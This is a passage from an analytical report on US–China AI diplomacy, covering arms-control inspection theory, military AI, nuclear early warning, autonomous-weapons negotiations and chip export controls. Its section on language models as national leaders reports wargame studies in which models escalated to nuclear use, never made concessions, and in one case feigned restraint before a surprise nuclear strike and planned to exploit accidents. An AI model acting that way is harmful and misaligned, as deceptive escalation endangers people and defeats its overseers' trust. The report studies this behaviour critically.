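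*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this reasoning to AI and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war. The strength of the argument depends on how quickly a lead in AI turns into power. If a few months' lead brings better products and somewhat better weapons, B can catch A cheating and respond. If AI systems sped up AI research so much that a small lead became a huge one, A might keep its payoff of 4 even after B caught it.

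### Inspection that reveals enough but not too much

If a modest chance of detection can deter cheating, arms control ought to be common. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why it isn't. They model two states that bargain repeatedly. One can arm in secret, and the other can respond with an arms race or an attack. (Their results also hold when both can arm.) A deal that relies only on the second state's own intelligence is possible when

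δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the total benefit of having a deal, which the monitoring side can use to reward compliance. G is what successful arming gains over being punished, k is now the cost of arming, and δ is the weight a state puts on the next period. The left side is the reward a cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Better detection makes a deal easier, and a weapon that a country can build quickly makes it harder.

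If a state's own intelligence is too weak, inspectors can raise the chance of detecting cheating. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned only whether the other side was arming, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. In practice, inspectors also learn other things. A visit that confirms a base holds no banned missiles can also show how best to bomb it. Inspections must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use the information to attack or win an arms race. In some cases, no level of inspection meets both conditions.

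Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War was such a case. Inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work. But he also lived in them, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

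Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies could count battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards. Checking armies and aircraft would have required inspections, and Britain feared that these would expose how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows that negotiators can sometimes ease the problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. The final treaty gave inspectors narrower access. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

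Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Their cases are therefore important, but the figure doesn't measure how much of that spending a better inspection method would have prevented.

### Why some technologies resist limits

How hard inspection is depends partly on the technology. If a military item looks like a civilian one, inspectors have to examine it more closely to tell them apart. If the technology is also widely used, inspecting it closely exposes many other military and commercial secrets. Researchers who sorted 24 weapons technologies by these two features found a clear pattern.

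| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell military from civilian** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: the best prospects for limits | Warships: states agree limits but avoid or restrict inspections |
| **Hard to tell military from civilian** | Nuclear material: states accept intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite weapons, cyber weapons: hardly any limits |

In the late 1970s Washington and Moscow were negotiating on both missiles and anti-satellite weapons. They signed a treaty limiting long-range missiles in June 1979, but the anti-satellite talks stalled, partly because Soviet negotiators wanted to count the Space Shuttle as a weapon and the Americans regarded it as a civilian vehicle. Almost anything that can approach a satellite to repair it can also damage it.

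AI looks more like the anti-satellite case. The same model can plan deliveries for a retailer or an army, and an inspector who examined it closely enough to learn its purpose would also learn much else of value. The same research suggests that governments should regulate how others use AI instead of what they possess. Use is easier to observe, but a violation would be detected only after it had done harm.

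But a technology's place in the table can change. In 1964 Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, and a proposed freeze on missiles failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos and the space rockets had grown much larger, so American analysts could tell them apart. AI's physical parts, such as large data centres, may be easier to count than its models are to judge, if engineers can check them without exposing what runs inside.

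### What the example leaves out

Much of the argument over AI diplomacy is really about what the payoffs are. Someone who thinks the shared danger is small sees a Prisoner's Dilemma, while someone who thinks it is large sees a Stag Hunt. If a second racer greatly added to the danger, mutual racing could become the worst outcome for each side. If racing alone were still the best outcome, the game would be Chicken, in which each side tries to convince the other that it will never stop.

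Some sceptics doubt that there is any outcome that both sides would prefer to racing. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing international order while its rivals want to undermine it. Coe and Vaynman's argument implies that intentions do not matter if inspection is good enough, because even a hostile state will comply when it has nothing to gain from cheating. The Cold War is evidence against Trachtenberg's claim of impossibility, since Washington and Moscow reached several agreements while working against each other around the world. But his objection is stronger where a rival expects to win the race. If a government prefers racing to mutual restraint, better inspection will not change that preference.

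Another simplification is to treat each government as a single person. Fearon acknowledges doing this too, and says that conflicts of interest within countries are very important in practice. The Soviet military resisted inspections for years, until the political leadership decided that the military was mostly protecting itself from embarrassment. In the United States, an agreement may need the votes of senators who dislike it. To win such senators over to a nuclear treaty in 2010, Barack Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex, even though the treaty's inspections drew on long experience with an earlier treaty.

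Coe and Vaynman think domestic politics is an obstacle only because adequate inspections are so often unsafe, but the 2010 fight suggests it can be an obstacle in its own right. Internal divisions can also help, since officials who disagree about why they want an agreement can still support the same text. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three reasons to negotiate: to disarm, to make war less likely, and to gain an advantage. He finds that the Nixon administration combined all three in the 1972 treaty on missile defences.

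Finally, governments deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose the two countries play the original game indefinitely, value each round at δ times the one before, and never return to restraint after either cheats. Lasting restraint is worth 3/(1 − δ), while cheating is worth 4 now and 1 in every later round, for a total of 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is better when δ is above one third. So even without a shared danger, two governments that care enough about future dealings can cooperate, provided each notices when the other cheats.

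Jervis therefore suggests breaking one large bargain into many small ones. Each side can then see whether the other has kept its word before risking much more. The approach works only if no single round is decisive, so it suits safety tests and incident warnings better than a halt to frontier training, where one secret success might settle the contest.

### Trading one dispute for another

When rivals can't find a fair bargain on one issue, they can use issue linkage, which makes progress on that issue depend on progress on another. Fearon gives the possibility of such trades as one reason few disputes are impossible to divide. Linkage works best when the two sides care most about different things, since each can then give up what it values less.

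In the naval agreements of 1922, Japan accepted a limit of three fifths of the American number of large warships, and in return the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, apart from Hawaii. The ratio alone would have left Japan exposed. But without nearby bases, the larger American fleet would have had trouble attacking Japan, and Japan's fleet could not threaten the United States.

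Linkage can also make cheating less attractive. In the example, suppose a country caught racing also loses a trade benefit worth 2. Cheating is then worth 4 − 5q, and the chance of detection needed to deter it drops from one third to one fifth. But the other country has to be willing to withdraw the benefit, which usually means giving up some of its own trade.

A linked agreement can fail for reasons unrelated to its subject. If two independent deals each have a 90% chance of surviving the year, linking them so that the collapse of either ends both lowers each one's chance to 81%. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to put aside the missile treaty signed that June, although nothing had gone wrong with the treaty itself. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers had always used arms control as one tool in a wider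 strategy for preventing war. On that view, a break in the wider relationship was bound to affect the treaties.

Demands can also backfire. In 1974 Congress made normal trade terms for the Soviet Union depend on freer emigration. Moscow rejected the trade agreement the following January and let far fewer Jews leave in 1975 than in 1973. Jervis describes a related danger, that each side can threaten to end a relationship the other values. Charles de Gaulle won concessions from France's European partners by threatening to break up the Common Market. Governments that foresee such pressure may avoid depending on each other.

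The AI dialogue is exposed to these dangers because the officials who run it also negotiate over tariffs and chips. Using the incident channel as leverage would be particularly unwise, since a government that closed it to pressure the other would stop receiving warnings itself.

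## Military AI and the use of nuclear weapons

The US and Chinese armed forces now use AI in work that comes before a decision to fight, such as finding targets, planning operations and steering drones. The Lima statement covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, so it does not limit these uses.

### What the two militaries are building

American forces used AI in their recent campaigns against Venezuela and Iran. Their main targeting software, Palantir's Maven Smart System, puts satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map, marks likely targets and helps staff match each one to a weapon. On the first day of the Iran war in early 2026, the military used Anthropic's chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets, or about one every 86 seconds, according to InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), which relays a Washington Post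 report. At that rate, a rule that a human must approve every strike could be met by twenty officers working around the clock, with almost half an hour to check each target, or by two officers with less than three minutes.

The Defense Department's January 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI-first" force that deploys new commercial models within 30 days of their release. It treats delay as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not reliably do what their users intend. It also directs officials to write contracts that allow any lawful use. Anthropic refused to allow its models in fully autonomous weapons or in mass surveillance of Americans, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk shortly before the Iran war.

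The department's main rule on autonomous weapons is a directive that the Biden administration revised in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that senior officials review most such weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. In June 2026 Trump ordered the department to update it within 90 days, but by late September the government had not published a new version, according to the Xinhua report *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026).

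In 2023 the US Defense Department promised to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years, mainly to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. It had delivered only hundreds by the deadline.

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), describes its modernisation in three stages. Mechanisation gave it vehicles and aircraft, "informatisation" connected them through networks, and "intelligentisation" is to add AI throughout. Chinese strategists expect the side that observes, decides and acts faster to win an intelligentised war, because it can break up the enemy's command networks without having to destroy most of the enemy's forces. AI also appeals to the PLA because decision-support software could help inexperienced or weak commanders. China has not fought a war since 1979, and its military press has complained for years that many officers cannot judge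 a situation or make operational decisions. However, such officers would also struggle to notice when the software was wrong.

The PLA showed some of this equipment at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, including large underwater drones, four-legged robots and uncrewed aircraft meant to fly beside its fighters. Reuters reported the following month that the state arms maker Norinco had presented a military vehicle running on DeepSeek's model, and that researchers in Xi'an said their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. These displays and claims do not show that ordinary units can use such systems in combat. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls the Chinese military's AI ambitions "clear but untested".

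Early-warning satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and radars then track the missile. AI can sort these signals faster than people can, but neither the US nor China has published much about how far it relies on AI for this. China has changed its warning system quickly. According to the Pentagon's December 2025 report on the Chinese military, China's satellites can detect a launch within 90 seconds, and a command centre can receive the alert within three or four minutes. The Pentagon believes China is preparing to launch its missiles, if attacked, before the incoming ones land. For decades China stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles, so it could not have reacted quickly to a false alarm even if its leaders had believed it.

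### How AI could turn a crisis into a war

In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson divides an AI crisis into initiation, action, effect and response. Her paper came out of an unofficial dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University and includes replies from US and Chinese participants. A crisis may begin because a model makes an error, a natural event distorts a signal, or a government uses a system provocatively. The other country sees only what the system did and has to guess why. If its response also relies on AI, that second system may fail.

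False warnings are the oldest of these dangers. In November 1979 a training program put a simulated Soviet attack on live American warning screens. In September 1983 sunlight on clouds triggered a Soviet satellite warning of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. He based that judgment on knowledge of how wars start, which was not in the satellite data.

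An AI system that warns of nuclear attack may raise more false alarms in a crisis, when they are most dangerous. If *a* is the chance of an attack on a given day, *f* is the chance of a false alarm, and the system catches 99% of real attacks, then the probability that an alarm is real is roughly 0.99*a*/(0.99*a* + *f*). On an ordinary day, with *a* at one in a million and *f* at one in 100,000, about ten alarms in eleven are false, and officers have good reason to wait. In a crisis, *a* might rise to one in a thousand, and if *f* stayed the same, an alarm would be 99% likely to be real. But a crisis also brings jamming, missile tests and troop movements that may never have appeared in the system's training data. If those raise *f* to one in a thousand as well, an alarm is only about 50% likely to be real, though officers who trusted the system's peacetime record would still put the chance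 at 99%.

Shorter decision times make such errors harder to catch. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the two countries, and one launched from a nearby submarine takes much less. AI could give leaders more time to think by providing a clear picture sooner. The benefit depends largely on whether commanders use the saved time to deliberate or to act earlier. In a conventional war they would be under strong pressure to act earlier, because a side that plans strikes in hours can destroy the forces of one that takes days.

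War could also start with an autonomous system that does something nobody ordered, such as a patrol boat that fires on a ship it has misidentified. The record with uncrewed craft is somewhat reassuring, since governments find it easier to forgive the loss of a machine than the loss of a crew. In December 2016 the Chinese navy seized an American underwater drone near the Philippines and returned it five days later. When Iran shot down a large American drone in June 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory strike because he thought it disproportionate to kill an estimated 150 people over an aircraft with no crew. But in both cases people seized or attacked machines. If a machine killed people, the victims' government would have to decide whether to believe it was an accident.

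AI could also make a government fear for its nuclear forces. Suppose a country has 100 missiles. If an attacker can destroy 50% of them on the ground and missile defences stop 10% of the rest, 45 get through, which is enough to deter almost anyone. If AI helps the attacker find mobile launchers in satellite images, so that it can destroy 90% on the ground, and better defences stop 50% of the rest, only five get through. Each improvement makes the other more threatening, so Chinese officials object to missile defence as strongly as to offensive weapons. Xinhua's *Chinese envoy blasts U.S. obsession with absolute strategic advantages at UNGA* (2026) reports that Sun Xiaobo, head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, listed America's planned Golden Dome missile shield among the causes of the arms-control stalemate.

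A government that fears AI could find its missile launchers can build more missiles, keep them on higher alert or plan to launch on warning. Launching on warning brings back the danger of false alarms. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, and its disarmament ambassador repeated that policy in October, according to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026). If China launched in response to a false alarm, it would break that promise while believing it had kept it. The fear can create this danger even if AI never becomes good enough to find the launchers.

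### Language models in the role of national leaders

Several researchers have tested what language models do when they command a country in a crisis. In an early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested five models, putting copies of one model at a time in charge of eight fictional countries, and found that all five tended to escalate. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a US–China crisis. According to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), which reports a longer experiment, those models were more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the scenario was framed.

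Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, which were described in words without a numbered scale. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and told only that model that it was an accident.

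| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it at least threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column counts all-out war whether a model chose it or reached it by accident. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the program's accidents pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the scale.

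No model ever picked any of the eight options that involved giving something up, which ranged from a token gesture to surrender. Nuclear threats and strikes led the other side to de-escalate in only 25% of the 268 cases whose aftermath Payne could observe.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games when the scenario had no deadline and in every game when it had one. Its win rate against the other models rose from zero to 75%. In one game, it spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint, then launched a large nuclear campaign just before time ran out.

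These results do not show that a model would advise a real president to use nuclear weapons. Payne ran few games, and deadlines appeared only in particular scenarios, so Payne cannot separate the effect of time pressure from that of other details in those scenarios. The instructions also described one leader as a risk-taker and told a rising power that its chance might not come again. Payne had no human players for comparison, and all three models are now well behind the frontier. The deadline result still matters for militaries that plan to adopt commercial models within weeks, because a tester who saw only the scenarios without deadlines would have called GPT-5.2 the safest of the three.

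The accidents occurred in 86% of games, and some models tried to exploit them. In one game, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its own accident had made it look unpredictable and that it could use this to its advantage. A human government might be tempted to do the same, which would make its opponent less likely to believe it when it truthfully explained a later accident.

### Why bans on autonomous weapons stall

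Diplomats disagree even about what a ban would cover. United Nations guidance describes autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Taken literally, that definition includes guns that have defended American warships against incoming missiles since the 1980s. China proposed a much narrower definition in 2018, limited to weapons that are lethal, work with no human involvement at any stage, cannot be switched off, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any military would want such a weapon, so China could support a ban on it and still build almost everything it is now developing.

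The possibility of a war over Taiwan gives both militaries a strong reason to avoid committing to a ban on drones that choose their own targets. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, said he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an uncrewed "hellscape" that would hold up a Chinese invasion for a month while other forces arrived. China also plans to use large numbers of drones. Both sides would jam radio signals heavily, and a drone that depends on a remote pilot is useless without its link, while one that can choose its own target keeps working. If only one side obeyed a ban, it could lose the use of its drones early in the war.

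Secrecy makes it difficult to reassure the other side. Military AI is hard to tell from civilian AI, and Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief from 2021 to 2023, adds in his reply to Sisson that an observer can hardly tell which military drones or satellites use AI. An inspector would have to examine the software, and learning how a drone recognises a tank would also show the inspector how to disguise one. The inspection problem that Coe and Vaynman describe is therefore severe for military AI.

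Software is also easy to change. A drone that needs its operator's approval before firing may need only an update to fire without it. An owner could alter a whole fleet within a day of an inspector finding every drone compliant. Negotiators could instead limit things that are slower to change, such as the number of drones, their range or where they may operate. But those limits would also apply to drones with human pilots, which both militaries want in large numbers.

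### Positions at the United Nations and the military AI summits

The main forum for rules on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The United States prefers voluntary guidelines and argues that the existing laws of war are sufficient. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States proposed five more years of talks, leading to a non-binding agreement.

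In September 2026, an expert group met in Geneva to finish a text that could become the basis of a treaty. On the last day, American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards removed, 谭 reports, citing the Washington Post. One would have required people to review AI-chosen targets before a strike. Others called for weapons to work predictably and reliably, and for their users to take ethics into account. The two delegations had about ten lawyers each, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

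On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee to call for negotiations on an instrument. Only the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, and nine countries abstained, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). In 2023, the United States had voted for a milder resolution on the subject and China had abstained.

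The CCW's review conference opened on 16 November with a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. A clear majority supported it. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how supporters weakened the text to win over Moscow and Washington. The protocol became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. Under the draft at about 2 a.m. on the last night, states would still "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words, and they were gone by 3:30. States agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and to decide afterwards whether it will be binding (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward, but the Red Cross regretted the lack of a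 clear mandate for a treaty.

These events cast doubt on what Bessent said on 20 November, the last scheduled day of the conference, about a Trump–Xi agreement on human involvement in military decisions. A government can promise to keep humans involved and still refuse to make the promise legally binding, but the September changes are harder to reconcile with such a promise. American diplomats helped remove the human review of targets from a text that had no legal force.

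China's position is less clear. It was not among the five countries that opposed the October resolution, and Løvold and JURIST both name Russia and the United States, rather than China, as the obstacles in November. Xinhua publicised the Washington Post's account of the September talks, which embarrassed Washington. But as long as others block a treaty, China can appear open to one without saying which of its own weapons it would give up. The new mandate may test this, since delegates drafting an instrument will have to return to definitions.

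Both countries have also become less supportive of the summits on responsible military AI, which began in The Hague in 2023. Both endorsed the first summit's general call to action. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, the United States supported a more detailed blueprint, but China did not. Neither signed the declaration at the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, although 35 of the 85 countries present did. China also does not support the United States' own 2023 principles, which have the support of 54 other countries, according to CNAS.

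### Narrower rules for nuclear systems and uncrewed craft

As the wider talks have stalled, more people have suggested that the two countries deal with military AI directly. In July, the head of the UN's disarmament research institute called for a pragmatic dialogue between them, according to *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (Yang, 2026). Scholars and former officials on both sides have proposed measures that would not affect most weapons.

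The most obvious place to start is nuclear command and control. CNAS wants technical experts to work out what human control over nuclear weapons means in practice. They would have to settle, for example, whether a model may recommend a strike or only report sensor data, and whether a warning needs confirmation from a second system that runs different software. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua argues in his reply to Sisson that governments must be able to demonstrate human control, because the person in charge often does little more than formally approve what the machine proposes. Demonstrating it is difficult because neither side will let the other watch its launch procedures, but the experts could still exchange written rules. These would not prove compliance, although an officer who objected to a dangerous new system could point to a rule that the government had shown to a foreign power.

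Kahl proposes adding a pledge that neither country will use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command and communications. This would address the fear of losing one's nuclear forces more directly than the Lima statement does. The pledge would be hard to keep in a war, because some missiles, bombers and communications satellites serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Sun thinks separating the two is often technically impossible. An American cyberattack meant to blind China's conventional missiles could therefore look like preparation for a nuclear strike. A peacetime pledge would be easier to keep and still useful, since an attacker would plant malicious software in a nuclear network long before a war.

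Sun's proposal to extend the human-control promise to other nuclear powers depends mainly on Russia. Soviet engineers built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if an attack killed the country's leaders. Most accounts say that a small crew in a bunker must still act, so Russia might argue that Perimeter already complies. Russia also has a reason to keep the matter vague. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that a nuclear threat can be more credible when it relies on an automated system, because the leader has less power to back down. Chinese diplomats may want something from Washington first. In October their disarmament ambassador said that the country with the largest arsenal, plainly meaning the United States, should make drastic cuts.

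The two governments could also share information about how military AI might fail. Kahl suggests a shared list of AI failures and incidents, and an exchange of testing principles but not code. Sisson offers three ways to decide which dangers to discuss first. Officials could multiply each danger's probability by its severity, count the scenarios in which it could arise, or start with the systems closest to deployment. Sun points out that nobody has enough data on military AI failures to calculate probabilities. He would start with systems close to deployment and keep monitoring the others. A shared list of failures could show an enemy where to attack. To avoid this, both sides could discuss types of error, such as a drone mistaking a fishing boat for a warship, without saying which of their systems had made them.

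Rules for encounters between uncrewed craft look the most practical. CNAS asks what would happen if US and Chinese autonomous ships collided. The two countries' 2014 rules for ships and aircraft that meet at sea assume that a crew can answer a radio call. New rules could set minimum distances, require uncrewed craft to identify themselves and say who may recover a damaged one. Kahl would also require a human to authorise any use of weapons in peacetime encounters. The other side could not see whether a human had authorised a weapon's use, but it could measure a ship's distance and course. Negotiators should therefore begin with conduct that both navies can observe.

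A dispute over a missile test suggests that China may be reluctant to give the advance notice of drone swarm exercises that Kahl suggests. In July 2026 China tested a submarine-launched intercontinental missile, and the United States and several other countries criticised the test in a joint statement on launch notifications. China's ambassador replied that its goodwill in giving notice "should not be hijacked by geopolitical calculations", according to Global Times' *China rejects US-led statement on missile test notification, warns against ‘political manipulation’* (2026). If giving notice brings public criticism instead of reassurance, Beijing has less reason to give it, so an arrangement for drone exercises would probably need a promise to keep the notices private.

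American sceptics object that talks encourage concessions to Beijing and would restrain the United States more than China, which they say broke a 2015 agreement on cyber theft. CNAS answers that diplomats can use talks to deliver warnings, and that the United States can negotiate confidently because it has an established policy on military AI. The second argument has weakened since CNAS made it in May, because Trump then ordered a revision of the directive behind that policy. The sceptics' objection is weaker against rules for encounters at sea, because the US Navy would see if China ignored a minimum distance between uncrewed ships and could stop observing the rule the same day.

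Xiao, also of Tsinghua, thinks the two countries must rebuild some basic trust before any confidence-building measure is possible. CNAS would start sooner, with the recently revived military-to-military talks. Those talks seem better suited to this work than the AI dialogue, which trade negotiators run. Naval officers already know how close two ships can safely pass, and they would have to follow any rules the governments agreed on.

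## Chips, rare earths and export controls

The officials in charge of the AI dialogue also negotiate over the chips that AI runs on and the minerals used in chips, motors and weapons. The United States can withhold the best chips from China, which can withhold refined rare earths from the United States. Both governments used this leverage in 2025, then suspended some of their restrictions in exchange for similar relief. That trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

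### How an AI chip is made

Nvidia and other companies design AI chips using software that comes mostly from three suppliers in the United States. The software helps them arrange tens of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the arithmetic, on each chip. In May 2025 the US government told those suppliers to stop selling to China. About five weeks later it let them resume as part of a trade deal.

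A factory then prints the design on a silicon wafer by lithography. A machine projects the pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, other machines etch it into the material below, and the factory repeats the cycle dozens of times to build up layers. Light with a shorter wavelength draws finer lines. Most machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while the most advanced use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. Chinese factories instead print fine patterns in several passes with 193-nanometre light, which takes longer and ruins more chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had a prototype machine that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

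An AI processor also needs very fast memory, because it constantly fetches the model's weights. Manufacturers stack memory chips to make high-bandwidth memory, then mount the stacks beside the processor on a shared base, a step called advanced packaging. A country with only half the memory its processors need can finish only half of them.

| Step | Main suppliers | Who can block it | China's substitute |
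|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States | Local tools for part of the work |
| Lithography machines | ASML; Nikon and Canon for older types | Netherlands, Japan, United States | Older imported machines, prototypes |
| Fabrication | TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung, Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Stockpiles, early production at CXMT |
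| Advanced packaging | TSMC, ASE, Amkor | Taiwan, United States | Local packaging firms |
| Refined rare earths and gallium | Chinese companies | China | None needed |

Washington can block steps in chip production that take place abroad because it claims authority over goods that foreigners make with American software or machinery, and nearly every advanced chip factory uses both. China has power over the supply of materials because it refines about 90% of the world's rare earths and produces nearly all of the world's gallium. Rare earth magnets move the wafer inside chipmaking machines, and gallium is used in radar and power electronics.

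### American controls and the ways around them

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). They restricted chips that combined high speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia kept the speed, slowed the connections and sold the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

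In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, more than three times the new limit of 4,800. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of about 2,400 and fast memory. Fast memory matters more for running a finished model than for training one, so the H20 was poor for building frontier models but good for serving them to millions of users.

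The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the reversal was part of a deal over rare earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15% of its revenue from the sales. In December Trump went much further and said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which matches the H100's computing speed and has better memory, if the government received 25%.

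The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put that decision into effect on 15 January. The bureau now reviews applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second case by case, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. The H200 falls within both limits, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do not. Exporters must certify that American buyers have enough supply and that the Chinese buyer has adequate security. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips, according to the Federal Register (2026).

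Supporters of the sales, most prominently Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, argued that they would keep Chinese developers writing software for American chips and take customers from Huawei. Opponents replied that Chinese developers lack compute more than anything else. The disagreement depends on whether demand or manufacturing capacity limits Huawei's sales. If Huawei can already sell every chip it can make, each H200 adds to China's total supply without displacing a Huawei chip. This is more likely, at least for now, because of the limits on Chinese factories.

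Chinese companies could also use American chips abroad by renting them from other owners, even though exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to sell advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, including its branches in other countries. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that BIS restated the licence requirement in guidance on 31 May 2026 because some exporters might have thought it had lapsed. The confusion came from the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration declined to enforce.

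### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed its rule on rented compute, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, although ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) gives the effective date as the 16th. Only data centres that were already supplying large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, instead describes the 90 days as applying to companies with pending chip sales.

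Under the rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will supply a "significant volume" of compute to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive. BIS will judge applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see. That exemption could be hard to police, since customers can use the same chips to train language models.

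"Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, or about 760 H200s, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). At 40% of their top speed, which is typical for training, these chips would need a little over two years for a training run the size of GPT-4's and about four months for one the size of DeepSeek-V3's. The threshold is therefore low enough to rule out frontier training in a single data centre. BIS adds together data centres that work as one, but a Chinese company could perhaps rent less computing power than the threshold in each of several unconnected ones. That would help it serve users, because separate groups of chips can answer separate questions, but it would help much less with training, in which the chips must constantly exchange results.

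The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt there if exporters report the shipments. BIS already presumes that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless the manufacturer shows otherwise. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule leaves designers in restricted countries fewer ways to overcome that presumption. In 2024, investigators found that some of Huawei's Ascend processors contained chips made by TSMC. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

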